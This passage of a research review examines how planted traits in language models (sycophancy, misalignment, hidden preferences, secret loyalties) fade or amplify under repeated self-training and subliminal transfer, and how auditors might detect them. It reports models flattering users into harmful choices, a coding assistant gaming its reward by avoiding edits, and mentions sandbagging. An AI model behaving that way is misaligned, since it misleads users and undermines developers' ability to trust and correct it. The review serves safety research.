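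The way a model generates text could overturn this expectation. Suppose a planted model always recommends the same obscure brand of headphones. In the next training set, people write 60 percent of the recommendations, and 30 percent of those name their favorite brand, which gives it 18 percent of the total. The planted brand has 40 percent. A model that samples would recommend the planted brand 40 percent of the time, then 16 percent in the next generation and 6 percent in the one after. A model that always gives the most likely answer would recommend it every time. In this simplified case, human text would remove the trait from the second kind of model only if people wrote more than about 77 percent of the recommendations.

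Some remedies for social bias also don't work on planted traits that developers haven't discovered. Writing a gender-swapped version of a biography, for example, requires developers to know which bias they are trying to remove. Ordinary human text can dilute a trait even if nobody knows what it is.

Human text also partly supports some planted traits. Many people praise famous politicians, so new human data would keep renewing a mild form of a planted loyalty to one of them. It would do almost nothing to renew a loyalty to a little-known company.

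## Seven personas retrained for many cycles

In those experiments, ordinary human text kept supplying the social biases, which nobody had planted. Roe and colleagues instead planted seven traits, mixed in no human text afterwards, and evaluated more than 1,000 models.

An operation is idempotent if repeating it changes nothing further. For example, once a number has been rounded to the nearest ten, rounding it to the nearest ten again leaves it the same. The title *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent* means that once a model has a trait, more cycles of training on its own output mostly leave the trait unchanged. The title describes only part of the result, because many traits faded. The main exception was continued DPO, which made several traits grow.

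### Planting and scoring the traits

| Trait | Typical behavior of a model that has it |
|---|---|
| Bliss | Answers everyday questions with mystical, emotional language about spirals and flames |
| Lucky | Gives superstitious, optimistic advice about fortune and signs |
| Hopelessness | Asked about morning routines, replies that it has never managed to stick to anything |
| Sycophancy | Praises a user's plan to replace all their books with rocks |
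| Misalignment | Recommends putting a whole bonus into one technology startup |
| NVIDIA bear | Warns users against buying shares in the chipmaker NVIDIA |
| Misanthropy | Tells users that human emotions will doom the species |

Roe and colleagues planted each trait by fine-tuning an ordinary model on a few conversations that mostly showed the trait in an extreme form. For each model and trait, they searched for the smallest number of these seed examples that raised the trait score above 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. These numbers sometimes differed by only a few examples. In one hopelessness calibration, 14 examples took the score past 5, 16 took it past 40, and 18 took it past 80. The linear illustration leaves out this kind of threshold.

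In each cycle, the latest model answered open-ended prompts, such as requests for advice, and the next model trained on the answers. The prompts did not hint at the trait but allowed answers to show it, which Roe and colleagues believe made amplification more likely.

GPT-4o-mini scored the answers for coherence as well as for the trait. To get steadier scores, Roe and colleagues averaged the judge's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the probabilities were 0.4 for 75, 0.3 for 80 and 0.2 for 70, the score was 75.6.

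Their criterion for amplification, a rise of at least 15 points in the fourth cycle or later, works best for traits of medium strength. A trait that goes from 3 to 15 points has grown fivefold without meeting it, and a model that starts above 85 can't meet it. The criterion is better for finding large changes in behavior than for estimating a retention factor.

### Restarted imitation

In the restarted SFT chains, most traits held steady or decayed towards the original model's level. Larger samples of answers preserved them better, in some runs for as many as 20 cycles. This fits the theory of iterated learning, in which more data per generation slows the return to the prior.

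In a few runs, the trait grew instead. The original Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.3-70B scored about 2 and 4.5 for hopelessness, yet some lineages of Qwen3-4B reached scores between 83 and 99. This happened with 14, 16 or 20 seed examples but not with neighboring numbers. Sycophancy also grew strongly for a few combinations of seed examples and sample size. In one set of runs with the lucky trait, going from 24 to 26 seed examples made the trait fade instead of grow, so planting a trait more firmly did not reliably help it spread.

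Small batches may have put some lineages close to a threshold. Suppose a model expresses hopelessness in 40 percent of its answers and the next model trains on 40 of them. The batch contains 16 hopeless answers on average, but about a quarter of batches will have fewer than 13 or more than 19. In the calibration above, 14 examples produced only a trace of the trait, while 18 made it dominant. The comparison is rough, because the seed examples were purer than a mixed batch and a judge's score is not a percentage of answers. But a threshold would explain why chance decided whether the trait grew or faded in some lineages, and why larger samples made them more stable.

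### Documents in place of conversations

Roe and colleagues also tested synthetic document fine-tuning, a rough imitation of web text in a pretraining set, in which the models write free-form documents instead of answering users. The models continued neutral openings, such as one about a teenager winning a science competition. One model with the bliss trait produced a kind of scripture, described in the text as a seed, with a request that readers share it.

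The tests covered bliss, misalignment and NVIDIA bear in four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Amplification occurred in 12 of 270 trials, or about 4 percent: five for bliss, five for NVIDIA bear and two for misalignment. This may be a slight overestimate, because Roe and colleagues read the answers in one apparent case of bliss amplification and could not tell whether the trait had grown.

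After changes to the batch size and learning rate in the amplifying cases, the traits decayed in most of the new runs but amplified again in several. Amplification was therefore somewhat less fragile here than in conversational training, though still far from reliable.

### Running the same lineage again

Roe and colleagues repeated selected SFT runs to find out how much the results depended on chance. They first kept the seeded model and changed only the random seeds for later sampling and training. The trait grew in none of ten repeats of a lucky run and five of ten repeats of a sycophancy run, both of which had originally amplified. When they also retrained the seeded model, neither run amplified again. The table combines these repeats with all their others.

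| Trait | Amplified with the same seeded model | Amplified with a retrained seeded model |
|---|---|---|
| Hopelessness, restarted chain | 20 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Hopelessness, continued chain | 16 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| Sycophancy | 5 of 40 | 0 of 40 |
| Bliss | 2 of 40 | 1 of 40 |
| Lucky | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| NVIDIA bear | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

Traits amplified in 25 percent of repeats with the same seeded model, but the rate was 60 percent for hopelessness and 6 percent across the other traits. Roe and colleagues call amplification "brittle". That word fits most of the traits better than it fits hopelessness, because hopelessness grew in most repeats once a suitable seeded model existed.

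The near-absence of amplification after retraining is weaker evidence than it looks. Because the calibration was so steep, the same number of seed examples often failed to plant the trait when training used a new random seed. Many of those lineages therefore started at the original model's level and had little or nothing to amplify, an explanation Roe and colleagues also give. A better test would retrain the seeded model until it reached the original starting score before running the later cycles.

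Only one of 170 retrained runs met the criterion, so noise in the judge's scores rarely produces a 15-point rise, at least in lineages that start near the bottom of the scale.

### Continued preference training

The DPO experiments used Qwen3-4B. In the first cycle, training made the seed responses more likely and the original model's responses to the same 100 prompts less likely. Every later cycle trained the latest model to prefer its own responses over the original model's, using 40 to 160 pairs of responses.

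Under this procedure, traits grew across a wide range of settings. Bliss grew strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment only slightly. Lucky and sycophancy also grew. In the main set of runs, the trait grew in every run with at least 80 pairs per cycle.

Roe and colleagues then used the same kinds of pairs but restarted from the original model in each cycle. The scores for lucky and misanthropy no longer rose significantly. They also tried to force lucky to grow by keeping the learning rate constant instead of lowering it during training. This raised the scores slightly, but the trait still mostly stayed level, even with 600 pairs per cycle. Much higher learning rates mainly made the models incoherent.

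Continued training alone is not enough to make traits grow reliably. Continued SFT produced much the same mix of growth and decay in hopelessness as restarted SFT, and continued training on documents produced no amplification in Qwen3-4B. Traits grew reliably only when training used preference pairs and the model kept its changes from one cycle to the next.

Any continued training changes a model, so a rise over time doesn't by itself show what caused it. *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) controls for this with a second continued chain, trained on fresh real data with the same procedure and amount of text. Roe and colleagues' restarted runs partly address the problem by showing that the pairs alone don't cause the growth. A continued chain trained on human preference pairs would show how much the traits drift when nothing in the data favors them.

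### Why preferences compound and imitation does not

Imitation trains a model to show a trait as often as its training data does. If 30 percent of the training answers show it, a perfect imitator shows it 30 percent of the time, and so does a perfect imitator of that model. Copying errors can change the rate, but nothing in the method steadily raises it.

A preference pair instead gives the model a direction, and the model can go further in that direction than either response. In an experiment in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Llama-3.2-3B normally wrote about 5.9 bold section headings per answer. SFT on answers with three headings reduced that to 4.4. But DPO with three-heading answers as chosen and two-heading answers as rejected raised the average to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Swapping the chosen and rejected answers brought the average down to 1.1,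 and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it close to the original, at 6.1. *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) similarly concludes that the gap between the two responses matters more than the absolute quality of either.

The compounding can be worked out for an idealized case. Suppose responses either show a trait or don't, and are otherwise alike. The odds of the trait are its probability divided by the probability of its absence. Let D be the logarithm of the model's odds minus the logarithm of the original model's odds, so that D = 0 means no planted trait. If the latest model writes the chosen responses and the original model writes the rejected ones, then training each cycle to completion gives:

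- imitation: D(t+1) = D(t)
- continued DPO: D(t+1) = (1 + 1/β) · D(t)
- restarted DPO: D(t+1) = (1/β) · D(t)

The 1/β term appears because DPO learns a score for each kind of response from how much more often that kind is chosen than rejected. With these pairs, the difference in score between responses with and without the trait is exactly D(t). Training then adds this score, divided by β, to the reference model's preferences. The reference model already has an excess of D(t) in the continued chain, where it is the latest model, but has no excess in the restarted chain, where it is the original model.

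With β = 0.1, the multipliers are 11 and 10, so a restarted chain should amplify the trait almost as fast as one that isn't restarted. The experiments don't show this, probably because training stopped long before completion. Each cycle made only one pass over a small dataset at a low learning rate.

So a more realistic assumption is that each cycle can push the model only a limited distance. If each cycle adds 1 to D and the original model shows the trait in 1 percent of its answers, a continued chain shows it in 2.7 percent after one cycle, 17 percent after three and 60 percent after five, because the pushes add up. In a restarted chain, every cycle starts again at 1 percent and gets one push, so the rate stays at 2.7 percent.

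This suggests that restarting works as a defense only if a single round of training can't move the model far. Roe and colleagues found that restarting held up under fairly aggressive settings, but the experiment with bold headings shows that one round of DPO can sometimes change a habit greatly.

Continued DPO makes the growth harder to stop, partly because β restrains the model only relative to its reference. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that when each round's model becomes the next round's reference, any bias it has picked up passes into the next training objective, where it can grow. Because the reference moves with the model, many small permitted changes can add up to a large one.

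The rejected responses also need not come from the original model. Roe and colleagues tried taking them from the model two cycles back, as might happen if a company compared its newest assistant with a slightly older one. The lucky trait still grew reliably, even though the judge gave models in the early cycles almost the same scores as the original model. The pairs therefore seem to have contained differences that the scores didn't reflect.

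An earlier experiment also found that a bias towards certain formats grew with repeated training. *From Lists to Emojis* (2024) compared one round of DPO on a fixed dataset with iterative DPO, in which the model wrote new responses each round for a reward model to judge. After its first round, on 20,000 pairs, the iterative version was about as biased as the one-round version was after 60,000, and further rounds strengthened the bias. The reward model's preference for those formats drove the growth here, whereas in Roe and colleagues' loop the newer model's responses won automatically.

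### Does incoherence act as a safeguard?

When a trait grew in the imitation experiments, the model usually became less coherent. One model with the lucky persona eventually wrote only clovers and sparkle emojis, and models with the hopeless persona repeated apologies or single words. In the document experiments, models became terse and repetitive as their misalignment grew. Roe and colleagues suggest that this trade-off is a natural deterrent, since a useless model is unlikely to be deployed or to pass on its trait unnoticed.

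Part of the trade-off may come from the measurement. A judge scoring superstitious optimism could reasonably give a page of clovers a high score, even though the model has stopped giving advice. Some of the recorded amplification could therefore be collapse into a phrase or symbol associated with the trait. If so, real amplification under imitation is even rarer than the figures indicate, and those cases are weak evidence about whether a trait can grow in a model that still works.

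The sycophancy runs are more informative on that point. Their answers became formulaic, with repeated praise of the form "You're not just X, you're Y", but remained fluent on the surface. They praised users for maxing out their credit cards, stopping their medication or replacing surgery with essential oils. Any reader would object to these answers, but a check for broken grammar or repeated words might miss them.

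Continued DPO further weakens the case for a safeguard. Coherence scores stayed relatively high in most runs as the traits grew. The scores fell sharply in three runs of the main set, all with 120 or 160 pairs per cycle and a low β, meaning a weak restraint. Sentences also became shorter, which a developer could detect but might not regard as a fault.

Roe and colleagues also measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next words at each point in a response. It rose in the amplifying runs and dropped only in the three that became incoherent, so the trait's growth was not simply a narrowing of the model's output. However, in Liu and Han's experiments on repeated sampling noise, three models became incoherent within three generations even though the variety of their word sequences stayed high.

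Roe and colleagues doubt, however, that any company would release the blissful models, because their answers were so long and strange. This safeguard depends on the trait being conspicuous, and the most worrying traits are hard to notice. A secret loyalty that affected only questions about one politician could become very strong without making any other answer less coherent.

### Two commercial cases

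Products are a harder test of the safeguard than laboratory personas. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The model stayed coherent throughout, so there was no loss of coherence to warn of the problem. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had done well in automated evaluations, and users in a small test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and went ahead. It began withdrawing the update within days.

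OpenAI believes that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. The company describes its post-training as starting from a pretrained base model, which is closer to a restarted chain than to a continued one. If this update also started from a base model, restarting did not prevent sycophancy, because the new reward favored agreeable answers within a single update.

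The programming assistant Composer is closer to the continued loop. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the company Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and releases a new version as often as every five hours. The model learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it received no penalty for code it had not written. Without intervention, the share of responses that made edits would have fallen steeply. Cursor noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward.

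A clarifying question is coherent and often welcome, so a coherence check would not have caught this habit either. Cursor caught it because it was already tracking how often the model made edits. A reward helped both habits grow, as it did with OpenAI's goblins, and nobody had planted any of them.

### How steadily do people prefer a trait?

In Roe and colleagues' DPO loop, the newer model's response wins every comparison. They see this as a stand-in for users who consistently prefer some trait, and name sycophancy as a natural candidate. Another candidate is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on tests of its abilities, because rewards for cautious answers might reinforce it.

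Real preferences are less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of human preference data and found that the chosen responses were somewhat more validating on average than the rejected ones. But ties were common, and the largest differences often came where agreement was appropriate. How strongly the data favored agreement depended on whether the user's claim was valid, on the topic and on how the data were collected. If 60 percent of the relevant comparisons favor a trait and 40 percent go against it, the opposing comparisons cancel much of the effect. The trait can still grow over many cycles, but more slowly than in the experiment.

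Preference training also doesn't always make models more sycophantic. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three families of open models on three measures of sycophancy after each stage of training. Preference training raised the score in four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The models' scores after SFT were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training.

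One of these models was the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Blank and colleagues found that its rate of giving in to pushback rose from 12 to 32 percent, while Yang and colleagues found increases of only 2 to 4 points for the same model and training stage. Both teams challenged correct answers, but Yang and colleagues used a series of increasingly forceful objections, and the model gave in about 60 percent of the time even before preference training. That high starting rate may have left less room for an increase, and their two other measures concerned opinions and personal advice. Their data cover one ordinary pass through training, not repeated cycles, so they are evidence about how often preference data favor sycophancy, not about whether a consistent preference compounds.

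### How far the results extend

Restarting between rounds of DPO is the clearest defense in these experiments, but Roe and colleagues concede that it would probably prevent companies from making cumulative improvements. Current practice also mixes imitation with reward-based training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate specialists for different subjects with SFT and reinforcement learning, then transferring their abilities to the final model by distillation. In a pipeline like that, a reward could strengthen a trait in one specialist, and distillation could then carry it into the final model.

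Roe and colleagues designed their imitation experiments to favor amplification, using extreme seed examples and no human text, because they had seen no amplification under more realistic conditions. Amplification was still rare, which is fairly convincing evidence against runaway growth from imitation alone. The experiments are less clear about how long a trait would persist in practice, since human text without the trait would dilute it.

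A more serious uncertainty is whether the results hold at larger scale. The training sets were tiny compared with commercial ones, and all the models came from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. Using 10 to 100 times as many examples seemed to bring diminishing returns, but Roe and colleagues caution that this may not hold for datasets of pretraining size. The DPO results come mainly from a single 4-billion-parameter model. All the prompts were single questions, so the tests would have missed a trait that emerges over a long conversation. Twelve questions per trait can also miss a good deal in short exchanges.

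The traits were also broad. Roe and colleagues thought a negative opinion of one company's shares was too narrow to survive many cycles, so for NVIDIA bear the judge scored general caution instead, in answers to questions about things like eating a lunch left in a hot car. A lineage could have kept or lost its opinion of NVIDIA without any change in its score, so the experiments don't show what happens to a preference for one particular thing.

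## An owl preference passed through ten generations of number sequences

Vo and colleagues tested a narrower trait than the seven personas, a fondness for owls, and passed it from model to model in data that never mention owls. Their experiment builds on subliminal learning, a finding that Cloud, Le and colleagues (2026) described in *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*. Cloud's team told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded every response that wasn't a plain list of numbers and trained a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on 10,000 of the rest. That copy picked the owl as its favorite animal more than 60 percent of the time, up from 12 percent before training. Numbers from a model without the owl instruction had no such effect.

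More serious traits can spread in the same way. Cloud and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code, which also made it endorse harmful goals in ordinary conversation. They then had it solve school mathematics problems step by step, and removed the 56 percent of solutions that were wrong or that a judge model flagged as suspicious. A student model trained on the remaining solutions still gave harmful answers to about 8 percent of neutral questions, compared with less than 1 percent for control students.

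*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) attributes the transfer to a shift in the teacher model's activations. An instruction to love owls moves the activations in a consistent direction, which slightly changes the numbers the teacher picks. A student that learns to predict those numbers acquires a similar shift, which also affects what it says about animals. When Blank and colleagues removed this direction from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, almost none of the preference passed to the student.

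The same shift has different effects in different networks, so the effect usually requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. Among the GPT models that Cloud and colleagues tested, only GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which reportedly share a starting point, passed preferences to each other. The researchers also proved that if the teacher is one small training step from the shared starting model, a small step of imitating it, on any data, can't move the student away from what the teacher learned and almost always moves the student closer. Real training takes many steps, so the theorem makes the effect less surprising but doesn't establish how strong it will be.

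Researchers disagree about how much this depends on the training method. Most experiments on open models use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small add-on whose capacity depends on a number called its rank. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect peaked at intermediate ranks and disappeared with full training, which updates all the weights. Blank and colleagues also saw it only with low-rank training. But Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, transmitted a hidden trait to Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, with full training and at every LoRA rank they tried. In most of the full training runs, the trait disappeared in later passes over the data. Full training can therefore pass on a hidden trait, but it may do so less reliably than LoRA results suggest.

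### Three lineages and two controls

Xie and Hu point out that research on subliminal learning had covered only a single round of training, and they suggest testing whether traits last through several. Vo and colleagues ran such a test with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba. They planted the preference by fine-tuning the model on 90 short exchanges in which every answer named owls. Only a third of the questions asked about an animal. The rest, such as a request to describe something beautiful, taught the model to bring up owls even when nobody had asked about animals.

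Every generation then followed the same procedure:

1. The latest model received 30,000 requests to continue a list of three to six random numbers with eight more.
2. A filter kept only the responses that consisted entirely of digits, spaces, commas, periods and hyphens.
3. A fresh copy of the original Qwen model trained on all the responses that passed, using LoRA at rank 16.

This is a restarted chain with no human text. Only the planted model trained on the word "owl". All models trained with Qwen's default system prompt, which gives the model's name and calls it a helpful assistant.

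Vo and colleagues ran three lineages to generation ten, each starting from its own planted model. They also ran two controls. One started from a Qwen model with no owl training and lasted two generations. The other started from a planted model that mostly answered the number requests in words, so only 444 of its 30,000 responses passed the filter.

### How fast the preference faded

The table shows how often models named an owl in answers to 20 questions about choosing an animal. Each model answered each question three times.

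| Lineage | Planted model's responses that passed the filter | Owl answers, planted model | Owl answers, generation 1 | Owl answers, generation 10 | Average retention factor after generation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65.7% | 100% | 53.3% | 20.0% | 0.90 |
| B | 96.5% | 100% | 58.3% | 18.3% | 0.88 |
| C | 86.7% | 100% | 55.0% | 25.0% | 0.92 |
| All three | – | 100% | 55.6% | 21.1% | 0.90 |

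The rate of owl answers fell far more in the first step than in any later one. That step also differs in kind, because the planted model learned from text about owls and all its descendants learned from numbers. In each later step, both models learned from numbers, so those steps can be compared with one another. At a retention factor of 0.90, the rate halves about every six and a half generations.

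The theory of iterated learning predicts that a trait foreign to the original model will decline. The slow pace of the decline is more surprising, because the training data consisted only of lists of numbers, yet each new model reached on average nine tenths of its predecessor's rate.

The owl answers also came from fewer questions over time. In generation one, between 15 and 18 of the 20 questions drew at least one owl answer, depending on the lineage, but by generation ten only six to nine did. A uniform decline in the preference across all questions would produce roughly this drop, though there are some signs that the owl answers also became more concentrated in particular questions. Vo and colleagues checked only lineage A for incoherent writing and didn't find it. That lineage's answers were more predictable to the original model at generation ten than at generation one, which is evidence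 against incoherence but could mean that the answers had become less varied.

With only 60 answers per lineage in each generation, the individual rates are imprecise. The 95 percent interval for lineage C at generation ten runs from about 12 to 38 percent. All three intervals exclude zero, so the preference had not vanished.

### What the activation probe measured

The activation probe, which measures how far a descendant has moved in the planted models' direction, shows slower decay. A score of 0.58 means that a descendant has moved 58 percent as far as the planted model at the head of its lineage. Vo and colleagues read the activations just before the model began its answer. They took each lineage's direction from the planted models of the other two, so that they never scored a lineage against a direction derived from its own planted model. The direction was nearly the same for all three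 planted models.

The scores were between 0.71 and 0.80 in generation one and between 0.56 and 0.58 in generation ten. The rate of owl answers fell by more than half over the same period.

Such a gap can arise because the chance of an owl answer depends on how strongly the model favors owls over every other animal, so a moderate weakening of the preference can cause a large drop in owl answers. The test settings may have widened the gap, because nucleus sampling with an 80 percent cutoff can exclude a weakly preferred answer from the output.

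Training on those 90 exchanges could also have changed other things about the model, such as its tone, and the probe would measure those changes along with the liking for owls. The control lineage that began with only 444 usable responses still scored 15 to 18 percent of its planted model's value, although its first student named owls about as rarely as the original model did. The lineage without a planted preference scored close to zero, so training on numbers doesn't by itself produce a high score.

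### Removing the default system prompt

The two measures separated completely when Vo and colleagues changed the system prompt for the test. The table combines the three lineages.

| System prompt during the test | Owl answers, planted models | Owl answers, generation 10 | Probe score at generation 10, relative to the default prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 100% | 21.1% | 100% |
| A prompt that calls the model ChatGPT | 97% | 1.7% | 67% |
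| None | 80% | 0% | 30% |

The probe stayed positive on every question in every lineage, even without a system prompt. Raising the temperature didn't make owls reappear in the answers. Without the prompt, the planted models named owls in 80 percent of their answers, so the keyword count still worked.

The split appeared in generation one, as soon as a model learned the preference from numbers. Models from that generation named owls in 100 of 180 answers with the prompt, but in only two of 180 without it.

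Nief and colleagues found the same dependence in one-step experiments. They gave Qwen a hidden preference for wolves using a system prompt that identified it as ChatGPT. At LoRA rank 8, the model named wolves in 98 percent of its answers under that prompt and in 1 percent under Qwen's default prompt. In another test, they trained Qwen under its default prompt and then switched off the LoRA add-on only at the word "Qwen" in that prompt. Little of the preference remained. The training seems to have tied the shift in activations to words that appeared in every example.

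That could explain the results without a system prompt. The prompt triggers most of the shift, and what remains without it may be too weak to change an answer. The remaining probe scores, from 26 to 31, were about the same as those of the 444-response control lineage under the default prompt, from 25 to 31. That lineage never acquired the preference, so a score of this size is not enough to show a hidden preference. The better evidence that something remained is that the control lineage's score fell to about zero without the prompt, while the scores of the three main lineages did not.

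Vo and colleagues then tested whether the shift could cause owl answers. They measured the average difference between a generation-ten student's activations and the original model's, and added it to the original model's activations as it wrote each word. At the strongest setting they report in detail, the original model named owls in 21 percent of its answers with the default prompt and 19 percent without any prompt. Adding the shifts from the two control lineages produced no owl answers.

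This shows that the student's shift contains the owl preference and that the preference can appear without the prompt. But Vo and colleagues measured the shift with the prompt in place, where the student still names owls, so the result doesn't show that the student produces the full shift without the prompt. The added shift was also very large, at 93 percent of the size of the activations it changed. At half that strength, only 3 to 6 percent of answers named an owl.

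### Looking for an unknown trait

This kind of steering could still help an auditor because, unlike the probe, it requires only the suspect model and a clean copy of the original. But Vo and colleagues already knew the trait was a preference for owls, so they could count owl answers. An auditor looking for an unknown trait would first have to choose a system prompt under which the student's shift was strong enough to measure, then read the steered answers and recognize what was odd about them.

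Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, examine the training data instead of the model. They look for the system prompt that would make the original model most likely to write a given dataset. They first train a prompt made of numbers instead of words, then ask the model to put it into words, and keep the versions that best predict the data. They tried this on number sequences from Qwen models that were told to love cats, dogs, eagles or owls. In 18 of 20 runs, the recovered prompt named the right animal.

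The method also worked on datasets that hardly changed the student's behavior. Hu and colleagues conclude that the trait was in the data but the student had failed to learn it. They then strengthened the transfer by adding 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt in both training and testing. This also produced transfer in Llama models that had shown little sign of it before.

A generation could therefore appear free of the preference even though the data still carries it. It is not yet known whether a model that no longer names owls can still pass the preference to its successor. Vo and colleagues suggest testing this by continuing a chain past such a generation.

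The method for recovering prompts was much less reliable when Hu and colleagues created the teacher's preference by adding a learned shift to its activations, which they compare to fine-tuning a teacher. Vo and colleagues planted their preference by fine-tuning, so the method might miss it.

### Why some lineages never started

The filter strongly affected whether a lineage got past its first step. Vo and colleagues planted the owl preference in eight models, using the same procedure with different random seeds. All eight named owls in every test answer, but the filter removed very different shares of their number responses. Six models lost between 3.5 and 39 percent, similar to the 23 to 38 percent that Cloud and colleagues lost, and the other two lost about 98 percent. The two groups did not differ in their answers about animals.

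A low pass rate mainly caused a shortage of training data. Vo and colleagues checked this by training new students on 444 responses from the planted model of lineage A. On an earlier set of questions, those students named owls in 3.9 percent of answers, compared with 36.7 percent for the student trained on all the responses and 2.5 percent for the original model. Passing on hidden traits generally seems to take a lot of data. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually rely on tens of thousands of examples.

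But the amount of data was not the only factor. Vo and colleagues also planted the preference with two larger LoRA add-ons, and the resulting models mentioned owls in 83 and 72 percent of sampled answers to number requests. The filter removed most of this output, and students trained on the rest almost never named owls. In one case, 4,467 responses passed the filter. Students with the ordinary add-on named owls in 1.7 percent of their answers after training on those responses, compared with 15 percent after training on the same number of responses from lineage A's planted model. The filter may have removed the responses that the preference influenced most, though the experiment doesn't establish that.

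A filter for explicit content can thus stop a hidden trait by accident, because it leaves too little data to learn from. A developer who needs a fixed amount of data might undo this protection by sending more requests. At a pass rate of 1.5 percent, collecting 10,000 usable responses would take nearly 700,000 requests, which is affordable for a small model. Vo and colleagues acknowledge that more requests could compensate for a low pass rate, but they did not test this.

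### Slow decay or a lasting remainder

Ten generations are too few to show whether the preference would eventually disappear. Vo and colleagues fitted two curves to the rate of owl answers. One falls by 9 percent per generation towards zero, and the other levels off at 23 percent. The curve that levels off fits slightly better, although the final observed rate of 21 percent is already below its floor. At generation 10, the curves predict 22 and 25 percent, a difference well within the noise. At generation 20, they predict 9 and 23 percent, so researchers could probably tell them apart with a chain twice as long.

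The probe scores are smoother, and they closely follow a power law:

score in generation t = score in generation 1 · t^(−0.11)

Under this law, every doubling of the number of generations reduces the score by about 7 percent, so each generation lowers the score by less than the one before. Vo and colleagues fitted the law to the first seven generations and used it to predict the next three. The predictions were 0.589, 0.582 and 0.575, and the observed scores were 0.587, 0.583 and 0.575.

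The match is close, but it tests the power law over only three generations, in which the score hardly changed. The power law predicts a score of 0.45 at generation 100. If the score instead kept falling by 1.5 percent per generation, its average loss between generations five and ten, it would be about 0.15 by then. The score also approaches zero under the power law, but it would take more than 5,000 generations to fall to half its generation-ten value.

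Griffiths and Kalish's theorem gives some reason to expect the owl answers to disappear, because the original Qwen model never named an owl in this test. If their share never fell below 23 percent, these networks would have to differ in an important way from the learners in the theorem, which is possible.

The choice of lineages also limits the result. Vo and colleagues fixed the seed for lineage A in advance and chose the seeds for B and C because those planted models had high pass rates. Lineage A had the lowest pass rate of the three and still ended in the middle, at 20 percent, so the selection doesn't seem to have slowed the measured decay much. But the average describes lineages that survived the first step, not what would happen to a randomly chosen planted model.

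### Other traits, other data and other models

An owl preference may also be unusually easy to pass on. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals and found that a preference passed through numbers only if adding the corresponding direction to the original model's activations could make that model name the animal. Neither worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. A secret loyalty to someone the model has little information about might not pass on either, because the model may have no clear internal direction for that person. Nobody has tested this over several generations of models.

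Every generation in the owl experiment trained only on its predecessor's numbers. One-step experiments suggest that mixing in other data would weaken the transfer. Hu and colleagues replaced some of the number sequences from animal-loving Qwen models with random numbers or with numbers from an ordinary Qwen model. The student's preference generally changed less as they replaced more of the sequences. Clarke and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the transfer nearly disappeared when a quarter of the data came from an unbiased teacher.

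The linear illustration would predict a loss of only about a quarter in that case, so hidden traits seem much more sensitive to dilution than the equation assumes. A modest share of human data might remove the trait from a lineage like these within a few generations. But the evidence comes from mixing numbers with other numbers, and ordinary text may not dilute a trait as well. Clarke and colleagues also found that adding clean data can strengthen a trait under some conditions.

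Paraphrasing is a less dependable remedy, especially if the model that rewrites the text has the trait. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), versions of GPT-4.1 nano with a planted trait paraphrased unrelated sentences. Students trained on these paraphrases picked up two of the five traits strongly and two weakly, despite filters for any mention of them.

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) tests a penalty that keeps the student close to its original model early in training, much like the one that confined the goblin habit in small models. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, the penalty reduced hidden traits more than paraphrasing did and preserved most of the student's improvement on its intended task. It worked less well when applied late in training. In the same experiments, traits appeared and then faded within a single training run,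 so how much a generation inherits may depend on when its training stops.

Changing the starting model would probably do more than any of these measures to block transmission through numbers. When Cloud and colleagues paired GPT-4.1 nano with Qwen2.5-7B, preferences did not reliably pass between them. A developer who pretrains a new model for each major release would therefore prevent this transmission, but one who keeps fine-tuning copies of the same model would not. This protection may not extend to more varied data, because Hu and colleagues note recent evidence that traits can pass between different models when the prompts cover a broad range of subjects. Most synthetic data is also ordinary language, and any model can learn a preference from text that openly expresses it.

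## Selecting a model's own outputs: consistency training and curated loops

The filter in the owl experiment checked only the format of the number lists, and the preference for owls faded by about a tenth in each generation after the first. Developers more often filter a model's outputs for quality. If outputs with a planted trait pass such a filter even slightly more often than other outputs, selection slows the fading and can make the trait grow instead.

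### A trait's odds under selection

Suppose a fraction x of a model's outputs show a trait, which makes its odds x / (1 − x), and a filter keeps a fraction k₁ of those outputs and k₀ of the rest. The odds in the filtered data are then:

x·k₁ / ((1 − x)·k₀) = s · x / (1 − x), with s = k₁/k₀

If every model copies its training data faithfully and the filter stays the same, each generation multiplies the trait's odds by s. The trait's share can approach 100 percent but never pass it, unlike in the linear illustration.

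For a trait to grow from 1 percent of outputs to 50 percent, its odds must rise from 1:99 to 1:1, a factor of 99. If selection multiplies the odds by s each generation, this takes ln 99 / ln s generations. The table assumes a filter that keeps half of the outputs without the trait.

| Outputs with the trait that the filter keeps | s | Generations from 1% to 50% |
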